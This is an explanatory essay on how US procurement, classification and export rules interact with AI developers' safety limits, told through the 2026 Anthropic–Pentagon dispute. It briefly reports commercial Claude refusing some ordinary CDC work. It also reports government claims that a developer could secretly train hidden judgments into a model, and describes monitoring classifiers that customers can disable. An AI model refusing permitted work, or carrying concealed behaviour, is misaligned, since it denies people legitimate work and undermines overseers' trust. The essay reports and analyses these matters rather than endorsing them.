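# Military procurement, secrecy and export rules and the safety commitments of AI developers

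## The rules on buying, classifying and exporting AI, and the dispute of 2026

Governments acquire artificial intelligence for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, mostly from private companies that built it for the civilian market. Three bodies of law govern this: procurement law (how the state buys), classification (what it keeps secret and who may see it) and export control (what may leave the country and who may receive it). Developers also make safety commitments, a term that here covers any limit a developer sets on how its AI is trained, tested, released or used. A government that wants to move quickly may see such a limit as an obstacle, and the two sides may then dispute whose judgment of safety decides. That dispute reached the American courts in 2026, after the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) demanded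 that the AI company Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use of its language model, Claude.

AI has both civilian and military uses, and Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, calls it the quintessential dual-use technology. He points out that other military technologies grew out of defence needs and federal money, whereas commercial firms pay for most AI development and aim it at civilian customers. The Pentagon is therefore one buyer among many, for a product that already has terms of sale.

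### How the Pentagon buys AI

A conventional defence purchase begins with defining a need, followed by funding, competition, contract award, testing and use in the field. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) counts six phases in a typical cycle and examines how Ukraine, the United States and Britain have tried to speed it up.

The main American rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its procedure for negotiated contracts lets officials bargain over every term, including what they may do with the product. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman notes that agencies often avoid this route for AI because it is slow and involves a lot of process. FAR contracts also give the government powers that an ordinary customer lacks, some of which are listed in Anthropic's *Brief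 of Petitioner* (2026), from its later case against the Pentagon. Officials can end a contract for convenience, even if the supplier has not breached it. They can order changes within the contract's general scope, negotiate a subcontractor out of a project, or refuse an award to a company they judge not "responsible". In extreme cases they can suspend or debar a company, normally after giving it notice and a chance to respond. The brief is one side's argument, but these powers come from the regulations.

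Federal agencies buy most AI by a quicker route, as ordinary commercial software. *227.7202-1 Policy*, in the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR (DFARS), requires officials to acquire commercial software under the licence customarily offered to the public, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. A companion rule, *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, gives the government only the rights in the licence and requires it to negotiate for any others. If the developer's standard terms ban a use, that ban therefore binds the government by default. Officials can cite the exception for users' needs to ask for different terms, but they cannot set those terms alone. An agency has even less room to negotiate when it buys the AI as an add-on to an office-software agreement, or through a government-wide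 price schedule whose terms somebody else negotiated.

An other transaction agreement is a flexible defence contract outside most ordinary procurement regulations. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), by the audit office of Congress, covers the Pentagon's authority to use them. That authority has limits: MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) describes a push to use these agreements for commercial products of all kinds, under statutes that still tie them to research and prototypes. A prototype agreement must also meet one of four conditions, according to DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University:

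- a non-traditional defence contractor or non-profit research institute takes a significant part;
- every significant participant is a small business or a non-traditional contractor;
- at least a third of the money comes from outside the federal government;
- a senior procurement official decides that the circumstances justify it.

AI developers fit the first fairly easily. In 2025 the Pentagon used this route for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

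Other transactions are attractive partly because they are fast. Bowne, who surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, found that they preferred contracts that were negotiated, iterative and quick, and he recommends other transactions for that reason. The drawback is that few of the terms are standard. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, stresses that the guardrails and the procedure for settling disputes are whatever the parties negotiate.

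Sometimes the developer has no direct contract with the Pentagon for the system that soldiers use. Instead, it sells the model to the company that holds the main contract (the prime contractor), which builds it into its own product. Claude runs on classified networks this way, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The terms that govern the model's use may then be in a private agreement between the two companies, and Tillipman warns that the developer's own deal with the government may not determine how the model is used in the field.

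None of these routes automatically gives the government a right to use a model against the terms of its licence. In a commercial purchase, the government must ask for wider rights, while in a negotiated contract or an other transaction, each side has to negotiate for the terms it wants.

### Secrecy and export licences

A government classifies information when it formally decides that disclosure would damage national security, so that only approved people may see it. The U.S. system rests mainly on presidential orders and has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage officials expect from a leak. To see classified material, a person must have a clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a need to know that particular material. A company needs a facility clearance, the official approval to hold and work on classified information. The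 Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's model does not become secret merely because it is powerful. But when the government uses the model on a classified network, the prompts and answers can be secret, and a safety team that would spot a pattern of misuse on the public service may have no records to examine.

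An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues licences for dual-use goods, software and technology, and the State Department issues them for arms. Britain's Department for Business and Trade and China's Ministry of Commerce license their countries' dual-use exports. The European Union has a common list of dual-use items but leaves licensing to its member states. The AI items worth controlling are advanced chips, technical know-how and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Export rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as a deemed export, so a laboratory may need a licence to share some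 of its work with its own foreign staff.

Licensing officers look mainly at the destination, the recipient and the intended use. They are largely not responsible for judging whether a model behaves reliably once it arrives. Developers sometimes refuse customers they could legally serve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

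### Four kinds of safety commitment

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them, which builds the tendency to refuse into the model's weights. Customers who hold the weights and have some skill in machine learning can remove that tendency. Researchers have repeatedly done so in openly published models with a modest amount of further training. Most customers can only send prompts, which sometimes persuade the model to comply but don't remove the tendency to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic, working with its partners and the government, fixed the problem. For national security customers, Anthropic makes separate models, called Claude Gov, and trains them to handle classified material that the commercial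 version may refuse.

Monitoring software runs alongside a model, checks what people ask it to do, and may intervene. Whoever runs the system controls the monitor, so a customer can switch off one that runs on its own network. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The district court found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot block anything or change how the model behaves. OpenAI describes having more control under its own Pentagon deal. According to Washington Technology, OpenAI says it supplies its models only through the cloud and keeps full discretion over the classifiers that monitor their use. If the deal works that way, the Pentagon could not switch those classifiers off without OpenAI.

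A usage policy is a set of contract terms listing what a customer may not do with a model. The customer cannot remove these terms without the developer's agreement, but it can break them. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on Pentagon systems and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The policy for the Pentagon was also looser than Anthropic's public one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

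The fourth kind, a frontier safety framework, is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for (help with making biological weapons, for instance) and what it will do if it finds them. The response might be tighter security or a delayed release. The customer is not a party to the framework and cannot remove it, but the developer can rewrite it unless a law prevents that.

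The dispute of 2026 was about Anthropic's usage policy, which the Pentagon could have ignored without changing any code. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model as a software company patches a program, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon could therefore run the copy it had, but it depended on Anthropic for the next one, and its officials came to argue that they could not trust a supplier who disagreed with them about the limits on use.

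### From first use to the removal order

The district court set out the history in its order of 27 August 2026, and the two sides disputed little of it. (They disputed the law: that court ruled largely for Anthropic, while a federal appeals court upheld a parallel exclusion on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.)

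US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In June the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, authorised Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic announced it as a prototype other transaction agreement, and the plans included prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. In August Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

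Throughout this period, the usage policy for Pentagon work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger, and its security agency granted the Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025 (in September, by Anthropic's account), when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, regardless of the developer's usage policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

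Anthropic's argument on weapons was about reliability, while its argument on surveillance was mostly about law and politics. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He added that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. As for surveillance, the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life on a scale that lawmakers never had in mind. Anthropic also had a technical worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A Pentagon engineer could in principle test the claim about weapons, but no test of the model would settle whether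 surveillance law is adequate, and critics can object that a company insisting on its own answer to that question has not been elected.

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The exchange was respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to switch. Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving operations, and the court found no evidence that it had tried to restrict operational decisions other than through the usage policy.

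Meanwhile, both sides hardened their positions in public. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on 12 February he spoke to the *New York Times* on the same theme. Newspapers published accounts of the negotiations from unnamed sources, which annoyed both negotiators.

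Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being insecure or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defence supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude that supplier. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

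At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, though Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

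Civilian agencies acted at once. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models that Friday, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within days.

The paperwork for the designation came after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated 2 March. In it he argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during operations, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated 3 March. One relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a source from national security systems. The other, Anthropic states, used 41 U.S.C.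 4713, a similar power under a 2018 supply chain security act.

The section 3252 letter had a much narrower legal effect than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from procurements for national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor, but did not forbid defence companies to do unrelated business with it. After the post, Anthropic had told its customers that a formal designation could affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contract work. The company also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took.

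On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer sent the removal order to its leadership (Anthropic's brief dates it 6 March). Every part of the Pentagon had 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. The ban covered all contracts with defence industry partners, and officials were to write it into current and future ones. The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement of the previous July.

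## The case for military use of AI for any lawful purpose

Hegseth and his officials hold that the law should set the only limits on what the armed forces do with AI, and that a supplier who wants tighter limits should not sell to them. Hegseth made this position official policy seven weeks before the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said a company can't sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it doing "Department of War things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Justice Department lawyers and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, defended the Pentagon in court. Together, the Pentagon and its defenders make four arguments, about accountability, dependence on suppliers, existing law and uniform rules.

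### What Hegseth ordered in January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from Hegseth dated 9 January. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the department issued two companion memoranda the same day, and Hegseth gave a speech on the programme three days later.

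Hegseth starts from the claim that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". His department must therefore treat slowness as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how reliably a model does what its makers intend.) He gives no estimate of either risk. His main orders were these:

- The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until about 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services.
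- The Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days to write benchmarks for a model's "objectivity", which would become a primary criterion in purchasing.
- The same office had to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, another primary criterion.
- The leaders of seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to show users a first result. One project covers AI agents for battle management, up to and including the steps of a strike. Another is GenAI.mil, the platform over which the quarrel with Anthropic began, meant for three million civilian and military staff.
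- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" gained the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and evaluation, certification and security approvals, as well as contracting and hiring. In remarks published by Air University, he said the Pentagon now treats such barriers as operational risks and "we are blowing up these barriers". By this reasoning, late systems endanger troops just as faulty ones do, and officials should weigh the two dangers against each other.

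The memorandum also redefines "responsible AI". In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth's section on the term, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", mentions none of them and sets two other requirements. Models must be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not the higher standard critics had wanted for AI.

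"Objectivity" is harder to define. A commentator quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what the word means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also a kind of tuning, and Hegseth gave no test for telling a safety refusal from an ideological one. He also left the wording of the "any lawful use" clause to his officials. He did not say who decides whether a disputed use is lawful, though the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first.

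### Who answers for the use of force

Few people dispute that, in a democracy, officials whom voters can remove should decide how the state uses force. Supporters of the accountability argument say that a company that sells AI to the armed forces but forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself, although voters cannot remove its chief executive. On this view, the company may refuse to sell, but if it sells, it may not forbid lawful uses.

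Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but writes that it may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Hegseth made the same point more angrily, contrasting the American people with "unelected tech executives". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a post in which Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon.

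O'Neill (2026), AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company which builds world-changing technology, sells it into the defence system and markets itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use it in its own defence. This goes further than Thayer's argument, which leaves the company free to walk away. O'Neill's reasoning leaves it much less room to do so, and would support compelling a developer to cooperate as readily as dropping one.

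Anthropic accepts the opening premise that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei said so in a public statement on 26 February, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. He disputes that withholding a product from one kind of use amounts to making such a decision. The Pentagon remains free to do the same work with another tool or without one.

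A deeper difficulty is that the executive interprets the law that binds it. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the officials who want to do something are also the first to decide whether it is legal. They often decide in secret, which prevents voters from holding them to account. This has gone wrong before. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret interpretation of a 2001 law. A special surveillance court had accepted that interpretation, but in 2015, two years after a leak exposed the programme, a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorise it.

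Supporters reply that somebody has to interpret the law, and that a company is a worse choice than the government. Congress can summon officials, courts can overrule them and prosecutors can charge them. In June the president added a written assurance, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which makes commanders and agency heads at every level of command accountable for respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. This reply is a good argument against giving Anthropic the last word on what is lawful, but a weaker one against having a second check on secret decisions, because all the checks it names depend on somebody outside finding out.

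### Dependence on a supplier in the middle of an operation

Michael says he came to this argument after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January and Anthropic asked its partner Palantir about the use of its AI in the raid. He was shocked at how far the Pentagon relied on Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), which reported on a podcast in which he told the story. The government's court papers describe what appears to be the same episode, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a military software vendor about an operation. They do not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its AI in the raid.

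The argument itself has more steps than the one about accountability:

1. Troops come to rely on an AI system and lose the habit of working without it.
2. A supplier who can withdraw the system, or attach conditions to it, can then leave them without it at the worst moment.
3. A supplier who keeps a right to object to some uses has a reason to do so.
4. The armed forces should therefore not rely on a system whose supplier keeps such a right.

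Thayer says that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter access, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if the supplier has no intent to sabotage.

Some of Anthropic's supporters find this argument persuasive. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who signed a court brief on the company's side, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in Hegseth's place he would probably have refused to use Claude as well. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, if the military fought an unjust war. Patel said an army can't give a contractor a "kill switch" on something it has come to rely on, even if the condition sounds reasonable. He objected to the steps the government took beyond refusing to buy.

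The best objection is that a limit known in advance does not give the developer a veto. A commander who knows beforehand that a model is not licensed for autonomous targeting can plan around that limit, just as he would around the range of an aircraft. The developer would also need a way to exercise a veto, and the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on Pentagon systems. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

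Michael replies that nobody knows the limits in advance. He told Pirate Wires that he put one scenario after another to Anthropic's negotiators, and that they kept returning to the company's own judgment or to a possible exception. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled saying. One of his examples, reported by The Republic, involves Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. In it, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to make out the target by eye. Michael considers an autonomous response low-risk here because it takes place in space. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" does not make clear whether it covers shooting down a missile with nobody aboard, and 90 seconds is too short to consult Anthropic. Patel also thought the terms ambiguous. Ambiguity is a reason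 to define the terms, however, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts on 4 March.

Government lawyers also replied that the limit may be built into the model itself, where a contract cannot control it. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that they told the court in March that AI systems are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that they called models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing on 30 July. In a written filing before that hearing, they argued that Anthropic could secretly train its moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it, regardless of the Pentagon's formal rights. They also repeatedly cited the commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

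The worry about hidden training is reasonable for any model the Pentagon did not build, but it is a poor argument for the "any lawful use" clause, because a supplier could sign the clause and still deliver a model with hidden behaviour. Better testing or a different supplier would address that risk.

The June memorandum contains a narrower remedy for dependence. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system in military use without the government's approval, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. The Council on Foreign Relations distinguishes the question of who controls a deployed system from the question of what it may lawfully do, and observes that this rule answers only the first. A developer could accept the rule in full and still refuse to license its model for autonomous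 weapons. The danger to troops of losing a system mid-operation therefore justifies a ban on switching systems off much more directly than it justifies a ban on usage limits. A supplier can still decline to provide its next model, and the government plans to address that risk by quickly bringing in several rival suppliers.

### Whether existing law is enough

According to CBS News, the Pentagon holds that federal law already prevents mass surveillance of Americans and internal military policy already restricts fully autonomous weapons, so contracts don't need to address either. A developer's limit is then either redundant, because it forbids only what the law forbids, or it overrides a choice that lawmakers left open. Amodei lent the argument some support by telling CBS that, as far as his company knew, the military had never run into either limit.

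Critics say that the law lags behind what AI makes possible. Amodei makes this argument about data that the government can buy without a warrant, and ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, develop it in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect, and argue that applying AI to this data can invade privacy, chill speech and enable discriminatory profiling in ways that current law does not adequately prevent. On this view, limits that go beyond the law are useful because they cover conduct that no legislature has considered, since until recently nobody could do it.

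In *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, the lawyer Michael Dorf thinks that mass surveillance may already be unlawful under the Fourth Amendment, and autonomous weapons under customary international law. He still finds that Anthropic had sound reasons to want explicit terms on both. A contract term that repeats a contested legal rule isn't redundant, because it settles between the parties a question that a court might take years to decide, or might never decide.

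The argument is weakest on weapons, because there the Pentagon relies on its own policy rather than a statute. Directive 3000.09 governs how the Pentagon reviews, tests and uses autonomous weapons. Hegseth can rewrite it, and the June memorandum told him to issue an update within 90 days. His January memorandum had already ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements of this kind. A developer that gave up its limit because of the directive would be relying on a rule its customer can change alone.

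Michael answers that the Pentagon works under many restrictions and safety tests, both its own and those of other regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration. He also told CBS that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Thayer's principle implies that those accountable to the public should fill gaps in the law. That is a fair answer to who should act, but the gaps remain until they do. The June memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" does not close them, because a practice that the law does not yet prohibit is not unlawful.

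### One rule for every supplier

The argument from uniformity is the most practical of the four and gets the least attention. The Pentagon wants to give three million people access to models from several developers, and to replace those models within a month of each new release. If every developer sets its own list of forbidden uses, a planner has to know which model is running, which list applies and whether the list has changed since the last update. The law already applies to everyone in the force and to every weapon they use. Supporters conclude that the military needs a single standard and that only the law can provide it.

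Different rules could meet the need for a single standard equally well. Congress could forbid a use for all suppliers, or the Pentagon could write Anthropic's two limits into every AI contract. The Pentagon also already handles varied terms, since its regulations direct officials to buy commercial software under the seller's usual licence. Hegseth's memorandum requires modular systems whose parts other companies can replace, which should make it easier to send a task that one supplier forbids to a different model.

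Supporters can answer that sending tasks elsewhere works only if another model is available on the same classified network, and Michael's complaint was that the Pentagon had come to depend on one supplier. Automation makes this harder, because when software agents pass a job from one model to another, a limit on any of them can hold up the whole chain, and there may be no person choosing the model at each step. However, this is mostly a forecast. From 2024 until the talks broke down, the Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's two limits, and the district court found no complaint about its performance from government customers apart from the refusals at the disease-control agency. Both limits also cover whole categories of mission, which a few senior planners can track. The complaint would be much stronger if the military had to work with ten suppliers and fifty narrow limits.

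## The case for letting developers keep safety limits

Anthropic's lawyers argued that a developer may attach limits to what it sells, and that Anthropic had good reasons for the two limits it refused to drop. They told the D.C. Circuit appeals court that neither of the company's lawsuits sought to force a contract on the Pentagon, and that the two sides should not work together if they could not agree on how to do so.

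Many outsiders took the company's side, for different reasons. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) summarises their briefs. The retired officers, 22 by Newsday's count, included former service secretaries and the former CIA director Michael Hayden. They objected to Hegseth's use of national security powers to punish a company that had displeased him, which does not imply support for the company's limits. Trade associations wanted stable rules for selling to the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google defended the limits themselves.

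These filings contain three arguments that people often treat as one. The first concerns the reliability of current models, the second gaps in surveillance law, and the third a seller's freedom to refuse a sale. Each argument supports a different kind of limit and would stop applying after a different event.

### Reliability and lethal force

Anthropic admits that Claude, like every AI model, can produce wrong answers and behave unpredictably. In most office work, a person reads the output and can catch a mistake, but that isn't possible when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was unsafe for this use because an error could contribute to the deaths of American troops or civilians. Amodei wrote that the company would not knowingly supply a product that put them at risk.

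The Pentagon has reason to trust Anthropic's judgment about what its model can safely do, because Anthropic trained the model, tested it before release and has seen it fail for many kinds of customers. A buyer lacks that knowledge. Manufacturers in other industries set limits on the same basis. A crane's maker states the load it can lift, and doing so doesn't give the maker control of the building site. But an engineer can calculate a safe load from the crane's design, while nobody can calculate from a language model's weights how often it will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. The developer has to rely on testing and experience, much of it in civilian work.

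Other specialists shared the company's judgment. Nearly 50 OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, told the court that the best available systems could not "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, was among them. These employees build rival models, and their employers stood to win the work that Anthropic lost, so they had no obvious commercial reason to help. Their statement is still expert opinion, not a measured failure rate.

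### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments offer some support, though they don't test targeting. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the 21 games. None gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and far more aggressive in those with a deadline.

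The deadline result matters most here. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have wrongly expected it to be cautious under a deadline. The nuclear figure is harder to interpret. The models played only one another, so the games can't show whether human leaders would have done better under the same rules, and a model may treat an invented war as a game to win. Newer models have also replaced the three tested.

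In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what to do in 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects such as military escalation, intervention and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some country bias, often recommending milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A military that switched suppliers could therefore get different advice in the same crisis without knowing why. The study also weakens the developers' claim to special knowledge, because outside researchers found these differences by asking questions that any buyer could ask.

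Neither experiment had a model choose targets from sensor data, which is closer to what Anthropic's limit covers. The experiments justify distrusting untested models in military decisions and keeping a limit until someone has tested them, but they don't show that the developer should be the only judge. The Pentagon knows the weapon, the mission and the enemy better than Anthropic does, and Anthropic itself says the government tests every model in several layers before using it. A fair test would also compare the model with the soldiers or older automatic systems it would replace, since they make mistakes too.

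The reliability argument stops applying once models are reliable enough. Amodei accepts this, but he named no error rate or test that would satisfy him, so the Pentagon could not tell when the limit would end. Shooting down a missile and picking out one person in a crowded street require very different levels of reliability, so a sound limit would set a standard for each. Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be expected to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops do. This argument would still hold if models improved, because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and greater accuracy doesn't make a weapon more likely to do so.

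Some critics think Anthropic's ban on full autonomy is too narrow. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and other groups backed neither side in March. They argued that the Pentagon's existing use of Claude is illegal because people get too little time to check whether the targets Claude selects are lawful. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups, later repeated that a ban on full autonomy does not go far enough. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. This answers the groups' objection only if those humans have enough time to decide well. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, a person who has seconds to approve a list can also miss its errors. Anthropic's line between full and partial autonomy therefore depends on a human check that the company cannot observe.

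### Surveillance that the law did not foresee

The case for the surveillance limit rests mainly on the claim that American law permits things lawmakers never imagined. The ACLU and CDT reviewed the relevant rules as they stood in March 2026. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain records from companies that carry or store communications. It does not cover data brokers, which compile records from apps, websites and credit bureaus and sell them. The Pentagon maintains that its purchases of such data also fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under its 2016 manual, anything the public can buy is "publicly available", and staff may collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe that a departmental function requires it.

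The Constitution might fill the gap, but intelligence officials read it narrowly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to demand seven days of past location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls that decision narrow and says it does not address purchases. In a 2021 memorandum, the agency acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff need only internal approval to search the data. Five parts of the Pentagon have also bought access to internet records that can reveal which websites people visit. The ACLU and CDT are advocacy groups, but much of this evidence comes from officials' own letters and memoranda.

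AI makes such data more revealing. A purchased file might hold the movements of thousands of phones without naming their owners. A model can match the phones to people, add their browsing records and social media posts, and work out where they work, where they worship and where their children go to school. ACLU and CDT write that datasets of this kind once took dozens of analysts weeks or months to go through. The shortage of analysts protected people's privacy even without help from the law, and AI removes that protection. AI also makes mistakes. American police have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after face-recognition software misidentified them. More accurate models would reduce such mistakes but make the surveillance more thorough.

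Better models therefore strengthen the legal-gap argument, but Congress could end it by legislating on the analysis of bulk data about Americans. A ban would make the developer's limit largely redundant. If Congress instead allowed the analysis after open debate, the developer could still object on moral grounds but could no longer cite a gap in the law. Until Congress acts, the argument supports a limit on this analysis. It has little bearing on weapons, and it does not support a limit on lawful foreign intelligence, which Anthropic says it is happy to assist.

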